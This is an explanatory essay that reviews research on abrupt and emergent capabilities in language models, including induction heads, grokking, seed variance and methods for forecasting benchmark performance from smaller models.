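1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Flint" then also holds the information that "Ada" came just before.
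2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the second "Ada", with this copied information. The match is at "Flint", so the head gives that position a large weight.
3. The induction head copies "Flint" forward, which raises the probability of "Flint" as the next token.

This works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred in the training data. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head has already moved.

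Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. Before the rise, the models gave a typical correct token late in a text at most 1.2 times the probability they gave one near the start. Afterward, they gave it about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. In ordinary one-layer models, they never formed, and in-context learning hardly developed.

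The change is visible even in the overall loss. Normally the loss falls more and more slowly during training, but in this window it briefly falls faster, which leaves a bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues found no other point in training where this happened. The bump is remarkable because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it. It also can't be an artefact of an all-or-nothing score, since even small improvements lower the loss.

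The researchers tested the models on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book to see what had changed. After the bump, the models differed in two ways that an induction head would cause. They were better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the paragraph.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers altered the transformer so that each head could combine information from a token and the one before it, without needing a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small models made only of attention layers, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context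 learning.

For the larger models, the evidence was only correlational, sometimes based on just 15 saved copies per training run. These models may have learned at that point how to combine layers in general, with induction heads being one of several results. But the experiments on small models make it very likely that a real mechanism appeared quickly and improved predictions across many kinds of text.

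### Grokking

Language models usually improve at predicting their training text and new text at about the same time. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones.

Power, Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in *Grokking* (2022) with modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so filling in the missing answers was like solving a Sudoku puzzle.

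Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training equations correctly, but it did no better than chance on the rest. It barely improved on these unseen equations until about 100,000 steps. After close to a million steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Grokking was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise, and with more data the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. In a related task, when the network had 25 to 30% of the examples, removing another 1% of all the examples lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. On a few operations the network never got beyond memorisation, so a long wait doesn't guarantee that a network will eventually generalise.

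### How a logarithmic axis changes the picture

The famous graph of grokking makes the process look more sudden than it was, because its time axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. On a graph from one step to a million, the steps after 100,000 are 90% of the training but fill only the last sixth of the axis, which makes the rise in accuracy look abrupt. On an ordinary axis, the network starts to improve about a tenth of the way through the run and finishes near the end.

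A logarithmic axis has the opposite effect on events early in training. In large models, induction heads form only 1 to 2% of the way through training. That window would be a narrow strip at the far left of an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it is as wide as any other doubling of training time. Induction heads are therefore a better example of abrupt learning than the original grokking graph, even though they look less dramatic.

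Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis too, as Barak's post on Windows on Theory notes, but that axis shows compute. This is less misleading for forecasting because developers have tended to multiply their compute by a similar factor each year, so equal distances on the axis correspond to roughly equal periods of time. Within one training run, each step takes about the same time, so a linear axis is more informative.

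### Gradual progress beneath a sudden result

Even on a linear axis, grokking can show a long flat stretch and then a fairly quick improvement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening during the flat stretch. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums.

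The finished network adds by turning dials, much like the larger language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. It uses five dials, which turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 for each unit. To add a and b, it combines their two rotations. It then scores each possible answer c by how well the result matches the position for c on every dial:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

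where k runs over the five dials and α is the weight of each. If all the weights were 1, the correct answer would score 5, because all five cosines would equal 1. An answer that was wrong by one would score about −2, because the dials would mostly disagree with it. When the researchers removed any one of these dials from the network's output, its loss rose considerably. When they removed all the other frequencies, the network became slightly better.

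Knowing the final method, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did if they kept only the five dials, and how well it did on the training sums if they removed them. The training fell into three phases:

| Passes through the training data | What happened inside | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums | High |
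| 1,400 to 9,400 | The dials gradually took over from the memorised answers | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memorised answers faded away | Fell sharply |

During the middle phase, the network steadily built the method it would later use, though this progress was not visible in the loss. The memorised answers still interfered on unseen sums, so test performance improved quickly only once they disappeared. Training included weight decay, a routine technique that keeps shrinking the parameters. This favoured the dials because they need smaller parameters than a long list of answers.

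The final drop also took 4,600 passes, about a third of the training up to that point, so even the sudden part wasn't instantaneous. Weight decay doesn't explain every case, either. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without it or a similar technique, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found hidden progress in a task with no memorisation phase. A network sees a random string of 50 zeros and ones and must say whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd. There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions. A network that has found only one or two of the three can do no better than guess, because the answer also depends on the random digits in the remaining secret positions.

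Many kinds of network solved puzzles like this one. Typically both the error and the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. One might suppose that training tried combinations at random until it happened on the right one, but three observations count against this:

- Random search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt and less likely on each later one. In a million repeated runs, no network succeeded anywhere near the start.
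- The time to success depended mostly on the network's random starting values, and much less on which examples it saw during training.
- Random search would go faster with more attempts in parallel, but beyond a certain point making the network wider hardly shortened the wait.

Training adjusts the parameters connected to the three secret positions slightly differently from the rest, and it keeps amplifying the difference until it is large enough to affect the answer. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training time that passes before the error falls even to 49% approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

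In the dispute over scoring rules, Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by replacing an all-or-nothing score with a more gradual one. But with parity and grokking, even a gradual score such as the loss jumps, and the smooth change is visible only in the parameters. Measures of that smooth change are also hard to find beforehand, since finding the one for modular addition required a nearly complete understanding of the finished network.

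### Why identical networks learn at different times

Random starting values affect whether a network learns a task, as well as when. Zhao and colleagues found that some networks of a given size learn long addition while others mostly fail, and that larger networks are more likely to succeed. Their experiment on English grammar shows one reason why results can split this way.

Researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The statement "The unicorn that can sing will dance" should become "Will the unicorn that can sing dance?" A network can get this right by learning the structure of the sentence and moving the main auxiliary verb. Or it can learn a cruder rule based on word order, which would move "can" instead. Both rules fit all the question examples in the training data, so only the test shows which one the network learned.

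Researchers trained 80 networks of each size, identical except for the random seed. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither of two possible rules consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks were all more consistent, but a few had learned the wrong rule. Greater size made networks more likely to follow a rule, but it didn't fully determine which one.

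The ordinary training loss may show no sign of such a split. In the researchers' experiment with 80 partly rebuilt copies of a language model, the losses formed a single smooth cluster, even though the results on exam questions formed two.

In the addition task, highly successful networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied only depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied only width. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so someone who trained one network per size could easily place the threshold too high.

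*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for the cause of such differences in real language models. It uses Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. It tests models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. The main test checks whether a model, given a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, predicts the missing token.

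All ten models learned to do this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at smaller sizes. Those that succeeded learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring copies. For most of the 143,000-step run, copies were 1,000 steps apart, so the change took less than 1% of training.

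The researchers then gave the same prompt to the copies from just before and just after such a change, but forced some of the earlier copy's attention heads to use the later copy's attention patterns. They left the rest of the earlier copy unchanged. Altering 16 heads this way produced most of the missing ability. The rest of the network could evidently already do its part, but the heads had not been taking information from the right places.

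This is a small-scale version of the missing component that some people expect to turn a nearly complete AI system into a powerful one. But here the missing component was a set of attention patterns spread over many heads, and the model learned these through ordinary training, without anyone having a new idea. The test also covered only a few elementary skills, such as continuing a numbered list or identifying who received something in a sentence.

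Attention patterns are especially hard to learn in long texts. In one artificial task, a model had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right three cells, models began learning after about 100 steps. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

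A different design can shorten these waits without more scale. On another artificial task, a design called MLP-Mixer, which uses fixed connections between positions instead of attention, found the right pattern about ten times faster than a transformer. It isn't a general improvement, since it did worse on the coloured cells, but the result shows that an abrupt change can reflect a weakness of the current design as well as the difficulty of the task.

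### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If networks learn many skills abruptly, one might expect the overall loss to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it might fall smoothly instead. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with far more predictions than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

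$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Under these assumptions, the reducible loss of a model that has learned the first n skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes about the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills. The loss then follows a power law in model size, as it does in real scaling laws.

For example, suppose that α is 0.4, that every prediction needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on a prediction is 0 if the model has that skill and 1 if it doesn't.

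| Skills learned | Average loss | Share of that loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.004% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.5, so the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Yet the model learns each skill in a single jump. By the time it has 1,000 skills, one more changes the average loss too little to notice on a graph.

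To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 versions of the parity puzzle, each with its own three secret positions among 100. Some versions were much more common than others. They trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons in the middle layer. As the networks got larger, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, but the loss on each puzzle stayed high until the network reached a certain size and then dropped.

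The evidence from real language is weaker. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on several skills at once, as a person's height depends on many genes. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because many small jumps and one gradual improvement can produce the same curve.

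*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model often predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. The quantization model's account of how smooth and sudden changes can coexist could still be right even if its assumption about how long each skill takes to learn is wrong.

If the quantization model is roughly right, then, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that abilities develop smoothly. But the model also gives little reason to expect a leap in general ability, since a network that learns thousands of unrelated skills at different times will improve gradually overall. Many abilities would jump together only if they depended on something in common.

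### When several skills depend on the same structure

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility with an artificial language. Its grammar determined the order of words, and other rules determined which words could go together. For example, a tall man could walk to a building, but a tall telephone couldn't. Transformers learned the language from a stream of new sentences while also training on several small tasks that used it.

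Performance on several tasks began to improve suddenly at about the same points in training, when the model learned the grammar or the rules about which words go together. Lubana and colleagues would therefore call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together and the model acquires a structure that explains why. By that standard, in-context learning is a good example of emergence, but a jump on just one test isn't.

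They compare learning the word rules to percolation, the mathematics of how separate clusters join up. One row of dots represents things, such as men and telephones, and a second row represents properties, such as walking and being tall. Each time the model sees a thing with a property, a line connects the two dots. At first the lines form only small, separate clusters. Then, after a fairly small number of further lines, most of the dots suddenly belong to one large cluster. In the analogy, the model can now make inferences about pairs it has never seen, because the two dots are connected through examples it has seen.

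With N things and M properties joined at random, the large cluster starts to form at about √(NM) lines. For 900 things and 400 properties, that is 600 lines out of a possible 360,000. Each new sentence adds only a little information, but its effect on what the model can infer varies greatly. The theory also predicted how changes to the structure of the language would affect the timing of the improvement.

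Of these accounts, this one best explains how gradual training could cause a broad jump, but it is far from showing that general intelligence could arrive this way. The researchers designed the language so that all the tasks would depend on the same rules, whereas nobody knows how many important human abilities share one structure that a large model still lacks.

### How far the results carry over to frontier systems

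The finding about induction heads is the most likely to hold in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three newer models and asked the models to continue artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still better than chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The 3-billion-parameter model may have had other ways to do the task, and frontier models, which are much larger, could have more.

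Induction heads are poor evidence that scale causes leaps. In models of many sizes with more than one layer, they formed at about the same point in training and improved in-context learning by about the same amount. A frontier model would presumably form them near the beginning of its training, long before anyone outside the company used it, so they wouldn't make a company's next model seem suddenly more capable than its last.

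Grokking probably carries over least well to language models. The network that learned addition went through the same few thousand sums about 10,000 times before it generalised, while language models see most of their training text only once or a few times. As Lubana and colleagues point out, an explanation that begins with perfect memorisation is unlikely to apply when nearly every example is new. In *Omnigrok*, however, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic, so it seems to depend on the training setup as well as the task.

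Details of the mechanisms may not carry over even between small networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could make a network learn a different method for modular addition. If this happens with such a simple task, a frontier model may not learn to program or plan the way a small network learns parity.

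The variation between seeds is harder to dismiss. Larger Pythia models learned the copying task more reliably, so frontier models presumably all learn it. But there may always be harder tasks that are just within reach of the largest model, which it would learn in only some training runs. The experiments so far can't show whether this is true of abilities that matter, because the Pythia models in the seed experiment all had far fewer than a billion parameters.

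Abrupt changes on single prompts can also average out. When the Pythia researchers tried several versions of the copying task on the same model, the probability of the right answer jumped at a different time for each version, although many of the same attention heads were involved. On a benchmark with thousands of varied questions, such jumps would add up to a gradual rise in the score. The score would jump only if most of the questions depended on something the model learned all at once, which might happen if it had just learned to answer in the required format.

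## Whether jumps can be forecast

The 2022 definition of an emergent ability requires it to be both sudden and unpredictable. These properties are separate, because people can sometimes foresee a sudden change and fail to foresee a gradual one.

On word unscrambling, one of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, weak models score near zero, and scores then climb steeply as models get stronger. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) accurately forecast this climb from the results of weaker models.

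Forecasts can be wrong even when scores have not jumped from zero, as happened with the exam MMLU. The record score had been rising and stood at 75.2% before GPT-4. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT* describes an outsider's forecast, based on an estimate of GPT-4's loss, that it would score 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, making about a third fewer mistakes than forecast.

A company that foresees a sharp rise in AI capabilities has time to prepare for it. How far ahead and how accurately companies can forecast capabilities therefore matters more for safety than how suddenly those capabilities rise.

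### Extending a curve from small models

The most direct method is to fit a curve to small models and extend it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's coding ability. It assumed that the pass rate p, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, depends on training compute C as follows:

$$-\text{average of } \ln p = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The average is over problems, and α and k are constants fitted to small models. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a hundred times the compute raises this to 10%. This halves −ln p, from 4.6 to 2.3. Two more hundredfold increases would each halve it again, raising the pass rate to 32% and then 56%. The pass rate therefore rises smoothly from 1% to more than half.

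OpenAI recorded its forecast before GPT-4 had finished training. The formula works only for pass rates above zero, because −ln 0 is infinite, so OpenAI kept only problems that its small models solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI was therefore forecasting the growth of an ability that the small models already had to a slight degree.

The reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect shows how the method can fail. In this task, models judge whether a bet was worth taking, and some of the sensible bets happened to lose. Models before GPT-4 apparently judged the bets by their outcomes, and anyone who had extended their trend would have predicted a further fall in accuracy when it in fact rose.

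Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a similar formula to twelve benchmarks. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and used the runs with less compute to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Other teams had forecast a loss and then converted it into a score, but Krajewski and colleagues argue that this compounds the errors of both steps. They fitted their own curves only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so the results provide little evidence about whether an ability that has yet to appear can be forecast.

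Forecasts look less reliable across a wider range of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then shot up. Only the last pattern resembles emergence, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of abilities arrive suddenly.

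The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On a set of questions about conversations, one training dataset looked better than another when they used web text, but worse when they used computer code. Krajewski and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by sticking to one training method and forecasting only a short distance ahead, so the two results don't really conflict.

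*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single formula can fit all these patterns and that averaging the loss discards useful information. It proposes a neural network that forecasts from the losses on individual tokens. Researchers can also strengthen a weak trend by allowing more attempts per problem. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), the exponent relating compute to success on GSM8K rose from 0.12 to 0.38 with more attempts. This makes progress easier to detect, but a forecast of success in many attempts may be of little use to someone who needs the first one to work.

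### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024, they also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. The test program marks a question correct if the right option has a higher probability than every other listed option.

Here are three imaginary models answering the same question with four options:

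| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Loss on the right option | Rescaled share of the right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.92 | 40% | Correct |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | 40% | Incorrect |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 2.30 | 50% | Correct |

Models A and B have the same loss on the right answer, but one answers correctly and the other doesn't. Model C has a much higher loss and still answers correctly, because most of its probability is on text that isn't among the options. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict which of these models answers correctly.

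Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the most probability. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them has enough to compete with the right answer. In their data, models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones. Forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question might help, but it is unclear whether those probabilities follow regular enough trends.

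The problem seems less serious for short extrapolations. Krajewski and colleagues forecast total scores on several multiple-choice tests to within three points, even though results on individual questions were presumably as erratic as Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

### Shared abilities across public models

Ruan and colleagues made their forecasts without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and looked for a few underlying measures that would explain most of the differences. Three measures explained about 97% of the variation. The most important was roughly an average of all the scores and explained nearly 80% by itself. The other two reflected reasoning and programming.

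Within a family, the general measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, which is why a single curve based on compute fits them badly. For a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the three measures:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}$$

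where the S terms are a model's position on each measure and the other letters are fitted constants.

To test this, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and forecast the results of 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were good on four tasks known for emergence: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With dozens of models instead of about five, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. The researchers had to exclude more of the stronger models from the fitting for the two arithmetic tasks, because many had already nearly mastered those tasks and the forecast would have been trivial.

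They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This is better evidence than a test on old results, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that didn't exist.

The same method successfully forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent using only data from weaker models, and it gave programming ability a large weight. But the forecasts were tested on only GPT-4 for one of the two agent benchmarks, and on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the other, so the success could be partly luck.

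The method requires a model's scores on other benchmarks, so it is most useful for an existing model that nobody has yet run on some expensive test. To forecast a future model's performance, forecasters must first extend the trend for its model family on each of those benchmarks, which brings back the usual risks of extrapolation.

Kearns (2025) finds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main measure is largely a proxy for model size, and that the measures fit the chosen benchmarks too closely to generalise well. His alternative, which separates size from ability and allows for benchmark errors, made better forecasts on unfamiliar benchmarks. A proxy for size can still be useful for forecasting, but the poor generalisation is a bigger problem because a dangerous new ability might not resemble any common benchmark.

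### Making an ability appear early

If small models score no better than chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Researchers can get around this by making the task easier for the small models and measuring how much help those models need.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this with finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, so weaker models could succeed, and more examples moved the threshold further. The researchers described the threshold E after finetuning on D examples as

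$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where C is a fitted constant, not compute. They measured E for different amounts of data and then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a model normally sees in its prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will manage the task without finetuning.

They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 units of loss of the true threshold. It could predict jumps that needed up to 4.3 times the compute of the models it was fitted to on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common sense.

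An error of 0.1 can represent a lot of compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 takes about 2.7 times as much compute. Most of the errors were well below the limit, but a forecast that barely counted as a success could be off by about as much as the range it extrapolated over.

Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that a larger version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model to test the forecast.

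A newer method gives small models hints instead of training. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either cut off early or with some words hidden. They also let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. In every case, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. Without hints, models stayed near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. With half the solution's words visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

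More help has a similar effect to more scale, so one formula can cover both. Leaving out constants for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 \log C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where H is the amount of help. Researchers fit the formula to small models with different hints, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model.

This method forecast a large model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary curve missed by 13 points. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. In one extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two models forecast a score near 100% on competition mathematics, when the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

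This is a large improvement on finetuning, but the thousandfold forecast relied on a stronger model that was shown the full solution, and on averaging several training runs. With one run at most sizes, the average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points instead of 3.3, which fits the finding in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that models of the same size may succeed or fail depending on the random seed. Hints also require correct worked solutions, which nobody can write in advance for an ability beyond any existing person or system.

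### How small an experiment can be

All these methods require less computation if the models can be tiny. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters, if researchers carefully choose the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as how strongly the program adjusts the parameters at each step. Many researchers had concluded that the laws were unreliable below about 100 million parameters.

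Small models are very sensitive to their settings. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. One appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some earlier studies may therefore have failed to find regular trends because their models were poorly tuned.

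A curve fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters forecast the loss well at 268 million. That is about eight times the size of the largest fitted model and, because larger models also get more data, about sixty times the compute. At much larger scales, small errors grew until forecasts from different samples of training runs differed widely, mainly in the floor the loss would eventually reach.

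In addition, models with the same loss had similar abilities only if they had trained on the same data, so this kind of experiment can't show what better data would do. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments for improving a model's design, but don't claim that these experiments can predict particular abilities.

The table below compares the main forecasts of task performance. The last column converts each forecast's range from training compute into time, assuming developers increase that compute fivefold each year.

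| Forecast | What it predicts | Compute ahead | Error | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Coding success on solvable problems | 1,000 times | Small for most problems, larger for the easiest | 4.3 years |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores already above chance | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average | Up to 14 months |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on new tasks | Depends on knowing other scores | Much smaller than with compute alone | No fixed figure |
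| Snell and colleagues | When a score will leave chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Below 0.1 in loss | 5 to 11 months |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | A GSM8K score that starts near zero | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | 4.3 years |

Only OpenAI and Ruan et al. recorded forecasts before the results existed. The others fitted their formulas without the stronger models' results, which is a reasonable test but lets researchers report the formula that happened to work best. The longest-range forecasts also come from single tasks, and their success may not carry over to other tasks.

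### Reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning

Most of these methods treat pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as the source of ability. Leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, and they use tools and reason at length before answering, so a forecast based on pretraining compute leaves out much of what makes them capable.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the success rate R after compute C as

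$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is a ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway there, and B controls how steeply it improves. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, it reaches 40% at C_mid. With B equal to 1, ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and no amount takes it beyond 60%.

Performance early in a training run predicted later performance well, so developers can tell quite soon whether a run is worth continuing. However, different training methods had different performance ceilings, and a curve fitted to one method can't be used to predict how well another could do. The forecasts also covered only new problems of the same kind as those in training. Performance on these is easier to predict than whether a model trained on mathematics will become better at something else.

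Methods for forecasting from one model size to another are less developed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank with size, and at first the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model for the same compute.

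Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts of performance with up to a hundred times as much compute in two simulated environments. A rating like the one used in chess was much more predictable than the average reward, so the choice of score affects predictability here too. According to the paper, reinforcement learning still has no general principle for predictable scaling.

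Tools and long reasoning pose a different problem for forecasts, because they make a model's ability depend on how people use it. A model may fail a task if it has to answer at once but succeed if it can write pages of reasoning, run code or try again. Researchers can forecast some of these gains. Krajewski and colleagues included the number of attempts in their formula for coding performance, and its predictions were off by an average of about 3 points on results they had held back. Ruan and colleagues forecast how much stronger models would gain from reasoning step by step. But in both cases the technique already existed. Someone forecasting GPT-3's abilities in 2020 could not have included the benefit of step-by-step prompts, which researchers discovered after the model was trained.

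Long tasks are also expensive to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so making 100,000 attempts to detect a tiny success rate would be too expensive. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting a weaker model finish it, but they haven't tried this. Many forecasters instead extrapolate the trend in time horizons over calendar time, which combines all sources of progress.

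### Why a new idea escapes these methods

All these forecasts use existing models to estimate the constants in a curve, and a new idea would change the constants or replace the curve. Snell and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models with a different architecture or training method. Ruan and colleagues studied 21 varied model families, but all were language models trained to predict text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that even a change of training data could break the link between loss and ability.

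Small experiments can help to judge an idea once somebody has proposed it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested this on an old dispute about where to place the layers that keep the numbers inside a transformer stable. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before each block of computation instead of after it. Experiments with models of at most 134 million parameters pointed to the same answer, using about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. But the long-range forecast depended on an assumption about the lowest error each design could reach. The newer design stayed ahead if that minimum was the same for both, but the older one appeared to win eventually if the minimums could differ.

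That was a small change to a working system. But if Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI would seem useless until it was almost complete, early versions might have no scores worth extrapolating. Finetuning and hints wouldn't help either, because both work only on a model that can already make some use of them. To estimate when such an idea will arrive, forecasters have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often past technologies improved suddenly or how long earlier breakthroughs took.

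Forecasts could still help people notice a new idea after a company has used it. If a model beat the forecast for its scale by more than the method's usual error, something other than scale had probably changed. This would be hard for outsiders to judge because companies rarely publish the compute and data behind their leading models. GPT-4 beat the outsider's MMLU forecast by seven points, but it's impossible to tell from that gap alone whether OpenAI had a better method, better data or a lower loss than the forecaster had guessed.

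## How suddenly frontier AI has improved since 2020

A release far ahead of the earlier trend would be the clearest sign of a jump, and two long records can be checked for one. METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, goes back to a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2022. These records are better evidence than memory, because many people first noticed language models when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, so the number of users jumped that month much more than the underlying ability did.

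### Models that reason before they answer

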